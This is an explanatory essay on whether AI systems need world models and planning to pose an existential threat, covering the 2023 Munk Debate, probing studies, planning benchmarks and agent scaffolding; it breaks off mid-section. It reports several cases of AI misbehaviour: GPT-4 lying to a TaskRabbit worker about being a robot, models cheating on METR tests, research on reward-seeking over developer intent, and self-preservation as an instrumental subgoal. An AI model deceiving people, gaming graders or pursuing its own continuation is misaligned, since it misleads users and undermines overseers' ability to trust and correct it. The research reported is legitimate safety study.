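# Must AI systems plan and hold world models before they can pose an existential threat?

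## The argument at the June 2023 Munk Debate

An existential threat is a danger of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, which includes permanent loss of control over its own future. Researchers disagree over whether artificial intelligence (AI) poses one. Much of the disagreement concerns large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models first learn to predict the next piece of a text, then usually get further training in following instructions and solving problems. Sceptics say that language models lack two abilities, and that a machine with neither could not take over. The first is a world model, an internal model that a system uses to predict how a situation will change, particularly as a result of its own actions. The second is planning, which means comparing the predicted results of several sequences of actions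 and choosing the one that best serves a goal.

The best-known public debate of the argument took place in Toronto on 22 June 2023, when four scientists debated the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat" in a full Roy Thomson Hall. Max Tegmark of MIT and Yoshua Bengio of Mila, the Quebec AI institute, spoke for the resolution (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute spoke against it. Bengio and LeCun had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. Tegmark had led a call that spring for a pause in AI development.

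Partway through, the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, gave the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of "existential". According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording, the definition covers the premature extinction of Earth's intelligent life and the permanent destruction of its potential for desirable development. It would therefore include a future in which people survive but never regain control.

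Before the speeches, 67% of the audience backed the resolution and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting software then failed, and Griffiths called the evening a draw and promised ballots by email. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, first gave the result as 61% to 39%. A commenter on the post later shared the final tally of 64% to 36%, and Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. Nobody knows how many people returned the emailed ballot, as von Wendt points out, so the three-point swing may be noise.

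### World models and planning in LeCun's design

LeCun's complaint about language models makes most sense beside the machine he wanted to build instead. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper from the year before the debate, described an agent made of separate modules. A perception module estimates the present state of the world, s(0). An actor module proposes a sequence of actions, a(0), a(1) and so on. The world model, f, then works out step by step where those actions would lead:

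s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

A cost module gives every predicted state a number, C(s), which LeCun likens to discomfort. Planning is the search for the sequence of actions with the lowest total:

choose a(0), …, a(T−1) to minimise C(s(0)) + C(s(1)) + … + C(s(T))

The agent carries out the first action or two, looks at the world again and repeats the search. Control engineers have used much the same method, called model-predictive control, since the 1950s. The hard part, and the one LeCun cares about, is getting the machine to learn f for itself, largely by watching. Planning in this sense requires a world model, though a system could have a world model and never plan with it. LeCun said in a talk covered by Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence* that predicting the outcome of a series of actions is what allows a system to reason and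 plan.

LeCun calls this approach objective-driven AI. His slides for a talk at MIT a month after the debate, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2023), divide the cost into two kinds. A task cost measures how far the final state is from the goal. Guardrail costs, which the machine cannot alter, apply to every state along the way. For example, a delivery robot might have two possible routes. The first reaches the door (task cost 0) but knocks over a child (guardrail cost 100), while the second stops a metre short (task cost 1) and harms nobody. The totals are 100 and 1, so the robot takes the second. The safety of such a machine would depend on f predicting the collision and the guardrail assigning it a high cost.

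For longer tasks, LeCun stacks several world models, with the higher ones predicting further ahead and in less detail. His example is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. The top-level goal, "get closer to Paris", becomes "get to the airport" one level down, then "catch a taxi", then "go down to the street". When the world is unpredictable, the planner can sample several possible outcomes and prepare for the average or the worst.

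A language model computes something else. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, appends it and starts again:

p(x(t+1) | x(1), …, x(t))

The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* explains that during training, a separate program adjusts the network's weights to make the word that actually came next more probable. This procedure doesn't require the network to generate alternative futures and compare how desirable they are. The network may still acquire something like a world model by learning to predict well, but whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

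LeCun also had a mathematical argument against the procedure. Suppose each token has a probability e of making a correct answer impossible. Then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1−e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as the answer grows. If e is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time and one of 500 tokens less than 1% of the time. LeCun concluded on the slides that such models are "doomed" without a major redesign. The formula is correct under the strong assumptions that errors are equally likely at every step and impossible to undo. It does not apply to a model that can notice and correct its mistakes.

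### LeCun's case

The Hub (2023), a Canadian outlet, published interviews that Griffiths had recorded with all four speakers before they went on stage. Together with the debate itself they give LeCun's argument roughly this shape:

1. Language models do not know how the world works and cannot plan, and making them larger will not change that.
2. A system without these abilities cannot take over.
3. Machines that have them will not emerge by accident. Engineers will have to build them, starting with something about as clever as a mouse, and can test each version in isolation before making a cleverer one.
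4. Engineers will choose the machines' objectives and safety limits. A wish to dominate comes from evolution in social species, and intelligence alone does not bring it.
5. If a design cannot be made safe, people will not build it, and anyone who misuses AI will face better-funded opponents with more powerful AI.

From these he concluded that the risk was negligible, about that of an asteroid wiping humanity out.

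LeCun implied the second step more than he argued for it. He came nearest to arguing for it when he told The Hub that engineers struggled to keep the best systems running for an hour without a crash, so a takeover was not close. He gave far more attention to how the successors to these systems would become safe. In his favourite comparison, demanding a safe design for human-level AI in 2023 was like demanding safe turbojets in 1930, before anyone had a working engine. He expected safety to come from long and arduous engineering, as it did in aviation. Some technologies never become safe enough, and he recalled the nuclear-powered cars and rockets of the 1950s, which their backers gave up as too dangerous.

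LeCun told The Hub that current language models were "intrinsically unsafe", and that anyone who expected scale alone to bring them to human-level intelligence should expect the result to be unsafe too. He was calm because he did not expect scale alone to achieve this. People often shorten his argument to the claim that language models are harmless because they cannot plan, which he did not say. In his account, the lack of a planner makes the models less safe as well as less capable, because guardrails would be costs in a search for the lowest-cost action, and the models do no such search. He proposed objective-driven AI as the remedy but acknowledged that nobody had built it, so "we don't know if it works".

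LeCun also bet that autoregressive language models (those that produce one token after another) would disappear within five years, replaced by more controllable systems that could perhaps reason and plan. The bet runs until June 2028, but as of December 2026 he looks likely to lose it. The leading AI systems are still language models that write token by token, and they have become much better at reasoning without giving that up. "Disappear" was a little strong for what he had in mind, since the chatbot he sketched on the MIT slides plans the content of its answer by minimising costs and then uses an autoregressive language model to put the plan into words. LeCun has since left Meta, and Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* lists him as executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs.

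### Mitchell's case

Mitchell reached the same conclusion as LeCun for different reasons. LeCun expected machines to surpass people in every domain eventually and put human-level AI years to decades away, but Mitchell thought superhuman AI was too remote to reason about. She said that researchers had wrongly predicted it in the 1950s and 1960s, and that human intelligence is closely fitted to human bodies, needs and societies. Her version of the argument about missing world models starts with how babies learn from experience. They push and drop things to find out what happens, and much of what they learn is never written down. Because language models take in only text, she told The Hub that she doubted they could have the kind of knowledge people have.

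The case rested mostly on three further arguments. The first was that these systems have no desires or agency, and that people see minds in them because people see minds in anything that talks.

Mitchell's second objection was to the old story of a superintelligent machine that is told to fix climate change and does so by getting rid of humanity. She called this the fallacy of dumb superintelligence. She argued that a machine that misread the request so badly would lack common sense, and so would not be smarter than people in every respect. This is a fair objection to the story as usually told, but it does not apply to a machine that understands the request perfectly and has other aims. One commenter under von Wendt's post wished Tegmark and Bengio had made this reply.

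Third, Mitchell argued that society is resilient. She told The Hub that the only plausible danger came from people who used AI to do harm, and that even they would have to get through many layers of institutions and technology. According to Video Highlight, she said on stage that terrorists can already find instructions for weapons online. This kind of resilience protects against sudden shocks. When Griffiths asked her about people gradually handing decisions to machines, she replied that AI would not soon be able or autonomous enough to replace people across the board. Her answer to gradual loss of control therefore depends on the forecast that progress will be slow.

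She also corrected press reports that GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots) and lied to the worker about being a robot. Mitchell told The Hub that GPT-4 could not access the web, and that a person typed everything in and suggested TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs.

The log of the test supports only part of Mitchell's account. It comes from ARC Evals, the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI. *The TaskRabbit example* shows that the opening prompt did tell the model to hire a human and gave it a TaskRabbit login and a debit card. A researcher carried out every click and keystroke by hand, and once replaced a line of the model's reasoning with a hint to ask the worker for help again. But GPT-4 chose the commands, wrote the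 job advertisement, offered $20 and picked the worker. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model generated the reasoning "I should not reveal that I am a robot" and then, without being prompted to lie, claimed to have poor eyesight. The attempt failed because the CAPTCHA timed out. Mitchell was right that the headlines left out the human help, but she did not mention the lie, which was what worried people.

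### The replies

In his interview with The Hub, Bengio conceded that he did not think GPT-4 was dangerous by itself. He compared it to human intuition, since it blurted out answers that were usually good but sometimes completely wrong. He said it lacked "System 2", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for slow, deliberate thought. This is close to LeCun's own assessment of 2023 systems, but Bengio found it less reassuring. He said many people were working on the missing abilities and might find them in a few years or only after decades. Even twenty years would worry him, given how little the world had done about climate change over a longer period. Von Wendt at first reported that Bengio saw a 10% to 50% chance of existential catastrophe. Bengio corrected this in the comments on von Wendt's post, explaining that the range was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands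 among researchers at a workshop.

According to Video Highlight's summary, one debater responded to the point that language models have no goals by saying that a wrapper, meaning software around the model, can supply them. The TaskRabbit test was an earlier, crude example, in which a program around GPT-4 gave it an objective and a list of resources. A machine could also seek power without having power as its final goal. Bengio argued that staying in operation and controlling its surroundings are useful subgoals for almost any goal.

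Tegmark objected to the turbojet comparison. He said that trial and error works when a society can survive the errors, and that the damage a technology can do grows with its power. He was also less confident than LeCun that companies would hold back from a dangerous design. He told The Hub that researchers had long advised against connecting powerful systems to the internet or teaching them to write code, and that companies had already done both under commercial pressure. He named three ways superhuman AI could end badly: a rogue system could pursue goals that conflict with ours, people could deliberately use AI to kill, or machines could outcompete people in the economy, war and government until people no longer controlled their own future.

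### What the resolution asked

The resolution did not specify a type of AI or a deadline, and the speakers made different assumptions. Tegmark and Bengio were talking about superhuman AI, whenever and however it came. Mitchell meant the foreseeable future but didn't say how long that was. LeCun used the language models of the time to argue that there was no danger yet, and his own unbuilt design to argue that there would be none later.

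LeCun and Bengio also disagreed about what counts as a "threat". LeCun assumed that engineers would succeed in making AI safe, and so called the risk negligible, as an airline passenger might say of engine failure. Bengio viewed it as the airline's engineers would, as a serious hazard that they have to work to prevent. If LeCun was proposing solutions, Bengio told him, then there was "a problem that needs to be fixed". *Munk Debate on AI*, a later commentary, includes this exchange and also sets Tegmark's claim that the risk was "not zero percent" beside LeCun's that it was "negligible", although the two claims are compatible.

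The resolution covered all AI research, so the limits of language models could not settle it. If GPT-4 had no world model and could not plan, that would show at most that GPT-4 would not take over by itself. Mitchell's case for the safety of the whole field also depended on the missing abilities being far off. LeCun could not use that argument because he was trying to build a machine with those abilities, so his case depended on that machine being safe. Both cases also depended on the claim that only a machine that plans could cause a catastrophe. Two of Tegmark's three routes to catastrophe put that claim in doubt, because people can supply the plan in malicious use, and competition need not involve any single plan.

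## Do language models have world models, and can they plan?

Experiments can test LeCun and Mitchell's first premise, that language models lack a world model and cannot plan. Both sides agree that the models learn by predicting text, but they disagree about what a network must learn to predict it well. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, said in a 2023 television interview that predicting the next word really accurately takes understanding. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the same year that a network training for this task is "learning a world model", one that covers people and their motives as well as objects. LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning had argued the opposite in a 2022 essay, writing that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence, "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe".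 Mitchell, who quotes both camps in her 2026 essay in The Yale Review, sides with LeCun, again because the models do not learn by acting in the world.

In the mid-2022 NLP Community Metasurvey, 51% of 327 published language researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense".

Part of the difficulty is that "world model" has several meanings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists learned simulators, video generators and several others. For the argument about planning, the important difference is between representing the present situation, such as where the pieces are on a board, and predicting what an action would change. LeCun's f makes this kind of prediction, but most of the early evidence from language models is about representing the present situation.

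### Reading the board inside Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was just a list of squares, with no board or rules. Yet on new games the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, against 93% for an untrained copy. Memorised games cannot explain this, because a copy trained without any game that opened on the square C5, a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

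The network could in principle have managed this with a huge stock of rules of thumb about which squares tend to follow which. To find out whether it kept track of the board, Li and colleagues used a probe, which is a second and much smaller network:

1. They fed Othello-GPT part of a game and recorded its internal activity. At each of the eight layers, the activity for the latest move is a list of 512 numbers.
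2. They gave those numbers to the probe, which had to classify each square as empty, black or white.
3. They trained the probe on 80% of the positions, using the true boards as the answers, and tested it on the other 20%.

At the seventh layer, the probe got 1.7% of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got 26% wrong on an untrained Othello-GPT, so most of the information came from the model's training rather than from the probe itself. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later found that a simpler probe, which only takes weighted sums of the model's activations, can also recover the board. This probe has to classify discs by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is, rather than by whether they are black or white.

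Information can sit in a network without affecting what the network does, so Li and colleagues also edited the network's internal board. To change a white disc on square E6 to black, for example, they calculated which small changes to the 512 numbers would make the probe read E6 as black, made those changes from the fourth layer upwards, and let the network finish its prediction. If Othello-GPT used its internal board, its moves should then fit the edited position, and they did. Counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones, it averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if it had ignored the edit. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach.

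Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the search with seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy.

Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello, which is a tiny world. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023; the same Tegmark as in the debate) looked for something similar in Llama-2, a family of Meta models trained on ordinary text. They ran the names of about 40,000 places through the models and trained probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal activity. For the largest model, probes explained 91% of the variation in location and 84% of the variation in when historical figures died, but only 36% of the variation in location for addresses and landmarks within New York City. The model might have recorded only which country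 each place belongs to, with the probe learning the rest of the geography from its own training labels. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark withheld whole countries from the probe's training. Its predictions for those countries were clearly worse but still well above chance, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Gurnee and Tegmark called these maps ingredients of a world model, but said they are not a "dynamic causal" one. That seems right, because a map that puts Lyon south-east of Paris is not enough to predict what will happen if the trains stop running.

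### Taxi routes and planetary orbits

A good world model should also hold up when something unexpected happens. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, then reconstructed the street map implied by the directions each network produced. One network learned from the shortest routes between taxi pick-ups and drop-offs, and another from random routes. At least 96% of the routes they produced were valid. But even the map reconstructed from the network trained on random routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist.

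The researchers then forced detours by replacing some of the networks' turns with random legal ones. When one in ten turns was replaced, the shortest-route network's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 8%. The random-wandering network handled that easily, and still produced valid routes 74% of the time when three quarters of its turns were replaced. Othello showed the same pattern. A copy of Othello-GPT trained on random games kept playing legally after forced moves, but one trained on championship games failed immediately. This is a concern for language models because they learn from human writing, which is more like championship play than like random moves.

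For two years this was probably the best evidence that such networks only seem to have a map. Then *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) reported an accurate map inside the random-wandering network, whose activity encoded nearly every intersection. When the researchers inserted the code for one intersection and then fed in a move, the code for the correct next intersection grew most for 77% of streets and was among the five that grew most for 93%. The network had therefore learned to predict what an action will change from sequences of moves alone. It also encoded the direction of the destination, and removing this left its turns legal but made distant destinations very hard to reach.

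The network made mistakes when its internal signal for the current position was too weak. It packs more than 4,500 intersections into a small space, so their codes overlap. Late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, which almost never happens in the training data, the correct signal weakens and the signal for a wrong intersection can override it. Strengthening the correct signal removed much of the error. Beckmann and colleagues conclude that wrong directions don't prove the network has a poor map. However, their detailed analysis covers the more robust network, and the shortest-route network that failed at the first few detours may well have had a poorer map.

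Their result also weakens one of the 2024 study's few findings about full-scale language models. GPT-4 solved all the puzzles in a set of simple seating puzzles, but when two different lists of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible. Vafa and colleagues took this as a sign of an incoherent world model. On the taxi network, however, the same measure recorded a failure in 94 cases where the network had placed both rides at the correct intersection.

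In a second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The formulas they recovered were nonsense, and each of five samples gave a different one. They also ran a smaller test on three commercial models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without saying what the values were, and asked it to fill in the rest. Most of the answers were poor, although the models' training text must have included many explanations of Newton's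 law.

In a reply to this result, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. The original set-up had cut each coordinate into 7,000 separate "words", so neighbouring positions had nothing in common at the start of training. When the network received plain numbers instead, with some noise added to steady its predictions, what it learned depended on how many past positions it could see. It encoded the dimensions of the planet's ellipse when it could see 100, and the gravitational force almost exactly when it could see only two.

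The ellipse gave the better long-range forecasts, so training a network only for prediction would favor it. But an ellipse describes an undisturbed orbit and doesn't help work out what would happen if something pushed the planet. A planner would need the force law for that. Learning to predict well can produce either the ellipse or the force law.

Mitchell's recent argument starts from the same kind of failure in commercial chatbots. She calls their intelligence "jagged" because a system that wins medals in mathematics can fail at a schoolchild's problem. Her example comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The small ones still count, so the answer is 190, but every model the researchers tested did substantially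 worse on problems with such details. In people, skill at one task usually predicts skill at similar tasks. This isn't true of language models, so she concludes that whatever world models they have "are not like ours". In the Quanta Magazine podcast *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she said that science still lacks adequate ways to measure machine cognition.

Her conclusion is more modest than the premise she defended in 2023. Uneven performance is good evidence that the models' knowledge is unreliable and unlike a person's, but weaker evidence that they have no world model, since the taxi network had a good map and still took wrong turns.

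### A theorem about capable agents

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask what a system must have learned if it can already do many things. They imagine an agent that sees everything in an environment with a finite number of states and fixed rules. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it can pursue goals of up to n steps in sequence. Its chance of reaching each goal only has to be at least (1−δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

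They proved that anyone who can watch such an agent choose between goals can work out the rules of its environment. Take a robot and a sticky door. Offer the robot two ways to succeed: press the left button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times, or press the right button, then push it ten times and have it open more than k times. If each push really opens the door 70% of the time, a perfect agent presses the right button for every k up to 6 and the left one from 7 upwards. The switching point gives away the probability. If P is the true chance that an action leads to a particular state, the error of an estimate made in this way is at most

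√( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.25 when n is 10 and about 0.02 when n is 1,000. So an agent that handles long sequences of goals must have an accurate model of its surroundings encoded in its behaviour, whether or not anyone built one in. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that see only part of their environment and act partly at random, provided they succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent.

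This does not prove that ChatGPT has a world model. Nobody has shown that a language model comes near the required competence across such a family of goals, and the real world is not finite and does not let an agent undo every mistake. Richens and colleagues also proved that no world model can be recovered from an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. A model trained purely to predict the next token seems rather like such an agent, though further training on long problems makes that harder to argue.

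Even so, the theorem makes the first premise less reassuring. If the theorem holds even roughly outside its assumptions, a language model that became good at long and varied tasks would have acquired a world model in the process, without anyone first inventing LeCun's f. How well language models do on such tasks therefore matters a great deal.

### From Blocksworld to competition problems

The standard small test of planning is Blocksworld. A robot hand can lift one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. Say block C sits on A, and B stands alone on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. If the hand moves C aside and puts A on B first, it must then take A off again to get B onto C. The right plan is to put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B. A disguised version keeps the same rules but uses words unrelated to stacking. For example, "pick up" may become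 "attack", and blocks become "objects". A conventional planning program, which searches through possible sequences of actions, does equally well on both versions, while a system that relies on remembered text about stacking blocks does worse on the disguised one.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, used both versions to argue that language models cannot plan. In his group's tests, GPT-4 solved about a third of the plain problems and almost none of the disguised ones. In 2024 the group tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model (a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering). It solved 98% of the plain problems and 53% of the disguised ones, but fewer than a quarter of the plain ones that needed 20 steps or more. Kambhampati proposed having the language model generate plans and a separate,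 conventional program check them, sending back any errors it finds so the model can try again. Any plan that passes the check is correct, even if the model is unreliable.

Those results are now out of date. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on 360 new problems they wrote in eight domains from an international planning competition. Some of the problems had hundreds of blocks. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. A later revision added newer models.

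| System | Plain problems solved (of 360) | Disguised problems solved (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Scorpion Maidu had won one track of the 2023 competition. It had half an hour per problem on an ordinary processor, and the language models used vastly more computing power. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it sometimes recognised a familiar puzzle despite the disguise. In the four domains where it never did so, it solved only seven fewer problems when they were disguised.

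One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps, which also bears on LeCun's mathematical argument that errors pile up. If each step carried a 1% chance of a fatal mistake, a plan of that length would succeed about once in 35 million attempts.

It is less clear whether this is planning in the strict sense of comparing the predicted results of several courses of action. In Blocksworld, Gemini often used a known recipe of putting every block on the table and building the towers from scratch. Language models did best in domains with repetitive patterns of action. In Sokoban, where a careless push can leave a box stuck for good, Gemini solved 15 of 45 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Still, writing a 200-step plan in which every step is legal requires keeping track of what each action changes, and the premise was that language models could not do that.

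In a smaller experiment, a model looked ahead without writing out any reasoning. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku finishes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity already contained the idea of "rabbit", the word that would end the line. When the researchers suppressed that idea, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green". The model still produces one token at a time, but it can choose a token to suit a word that comes much later.

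### The physical world

LeCun has not changed his mind about language models, and his new company aims to build systems that understand the physical world. He likes to compare a language model with a four-year-old, who can clear a table. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in roughly 2 megabytes a second through the eyes, or about 10^14 bytes in total. That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model. The comparison is loose, because a byte of video and a byte of text don't carry the same amount of information, and many language models now train on images as well.

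In Blocksworld and the other competition domains, the prompt contains the complete rules, so the model is given f and only has to use it. Othello-GPT and the taxi network did learn how their worlds work, but those worlds had only a few dozen squares or a few thousand street corners, and a short list of possible moves. None of these results shows that a language model can predict how a stack of wet plates will slide. The orbit experiments suggest that it may learn a shortcut instead of a physical law.

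Many researchers share LeCun's wider doubt. In a survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The question did not mention world models or planning, so respondents could have had other reasons for their answers.

The first premise, as LeCun and Mitchell put it in 2023, is false of today's models. They keep internal records of the situations they deal with, and they can work out long, valid plans when given the rules. LeCun can still say that they have no reliable model of the physical world that they could use to control a body. A robot in a kitchen needs such a model, but a program that writes code or sends emails can do a great deal without one.

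## What agent systems added to language models

A language model may be able to write a 200-step plan, but it cannot carry out the plan on its own. The reply at the Munk Debate was that software around the model could supply what it lacked. This was partly true in 2023 and is mostly true now, though not quite in the way people expected.

### Tools and agents

The dispute over whether AI needs to act at all is older than ChatGPT. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting what he called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which finds and displays the best route but lets the driver decide whether to follow it. An agent would find the same route and then drive the car. Karnofsky thought even a very advanced AI could work like Google Maps, explaining which action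 would best serve some aim and leaving the action to people.

Google Maps plans by comparing routes through a model of the roads, but people don't generally fear it. Karnofsky's distinction therefore differs from LeCun and Mitchell's, because he thought the danger came from letting a machine carry out its plans.

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that tool AIs would become agents. He reasoned that a person who must approve every step is slow and expensive, so a company that lets the machine act will beat one that doesn't. Branwen also argued that agents would be more intelligent, because a system that chooses its own experiments and decides what to think about next learns more than one that relies on people to give it data. The commercial argument has held up well. Mollick (2026) notes in *Agency and Agents* that for years AI only responded to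 requests in a chat window, which is no longer always the case.

### The Simulators view

Janus, a pseudonymous researcher, argued in *Simulators* (2022) that a model trained only to predict text continues whatever text it receives, and is neither a tool nor an agent. It continues text that opens like a grandmaster's commentary in the character of a grandmaster, and text that opens like a beginner's question in the character of a beginner, mistakes included. Janus compared the model to the laws of physics and the characters to things that happen under those laws. Training corrects the model only for bad predictions, not for failing to bring something about in the world, so there is little reason to expect it to prefer one ending to another.

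Janus's argument supports Mitchell's point that language models have no desires, but makes it less comforting. The characters a model imitates can have goals, and a model that imitates a good planner well enough will produce good plans. The argument is mainly about models that have had no further training after pretraining.

### One small task, step by step

Scaffolding is the software that turns a language model into an agent. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a function that checks whether a year is a leap year but fails one of its tests.

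1. **Goal.** The scaffolding gives the model the request and a list of tools, such as reading a file, editing a file and running the tests.
2. **Proposed action.** The model writes a little reasoning, then a line asking to run the tests.
3. **Tool call.** The model can only produce text, so the scaffolding picks out that line and runs the tests.
4. **Result.** The scaffolding adds the output to the text the model reads. The function gave 1900 as a leap year, which it was not.
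5. **Revision.** The model opens the file, finds that the function only checks whether the year divides by 4, and excludes all years that divide by 100. Now the test for 2000 fails, because years that divide by 400 are leap years after all. The model adds that rule and every test passes.
6. **Memory.** The model reads the whole record again before each action. If the record grows too long, the scaffolding has the model summarise it and continues from the summary.

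In LeCun's design, the world model predicts outcomes and a separate search chooses actions. In an agent system, the language model does both, without having to compare alternatives. It may weigh several in its reasoning, or write the first command that seems likely. Often it hardly needs to predict, since it can make a change and see what happens. The tests serve as the outside checker that Kambhampati wanted. Trial and error works much better for software, where a failed attempt takes seconds and is easy to undo, than for a robot carrying plates.

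Scaffolding can also do the search itself. In *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 propose several next steps, judge how promising each was and continue from the best. On puzzles that involve combining four numbers to make 24, GPT-4 solved 4% when it reasoned straight through and 74% with the search. So scaffolding could already add planning to a model in 2023, at least for small puzzles whose steps are easy to judge.

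Auto-GPT, which the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, put GPT-4 in a loop and let users type in any goal. It became very popular but rarely finished anything difficult. It repeated searches and lost track of what it was doing. GPT-4's training had prepared it to write one good reply rather than to recover from a mistake thirty steps earlier, and it could read only a limited amount of text at a time. LeCun's argument about accumulating errors fits this case fairly well. One user named the program ChaosGPT and gave it the goal of destroying humanity, and it looked up nuclear weapons and posted on Twitter.

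### Training on long tasks

From 2024 onwards the biggest improvement came from changing the model. In reinforcement learning on long tasks, the model attempts a task many times and a grader, which may be just a set of tests, scores each finished attempt. Say three attempts out of ten pass, so the average score is 0.3. In a simple version of the method, each passing attempt gets a multiplier of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and each failing one gets 0 − 0.3 = −0.3. The training program then changes the network's weights in this direction:

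(score − average score) × gradient of log p(attempt)

This training makes everything the model wrote in the passing attempts more probable and everything in the failing ones less probable. A success can therefore reinforce a decision to open the right file two hundred steps earlier, which does not happen when a model learns only to predict the next token. Checking results and going back after a mistake help with many kinds of task, so the training strengthens them too. As a result, the model itself now does much of the planning that Auto-GPT's users had hoped to get from the loop.

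METR, the independent successor to the team that ran the TaskRabbit test, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on 170 tasks, mostly in software, ran each model on them and fitted a curve:

p(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. With a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6, a model would complete 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour ones.

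In the first measurements, the horizon rose from about two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about five minutes for GPT-4 and a little under an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. In February 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a margin of error from 6 to 98 hours because the test had too few tasks of that length. Stronger models have followed. An agent with a 14-hour horizon still fails half the time on tasks of that length, and real jobs seldom come with a clear automatic score, so the figure doesn't mean an employer could leave the agent alone for 14 hours. Even so, the growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that these systems cannot plan.

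### Does the training produce goals?

Janus's argument depended on a model that learns only to predict. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so it might give a model an aim, even if only to score well. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) described models that cheated on its tests while aware that the user would not want them to.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model seeks a high score or does what its developers intend. They used snapshots from the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, in a version without safety training. Both kinds of model behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, so the researchers trained two copies of each snapshot on invented documents that separated the two goals. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while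 OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

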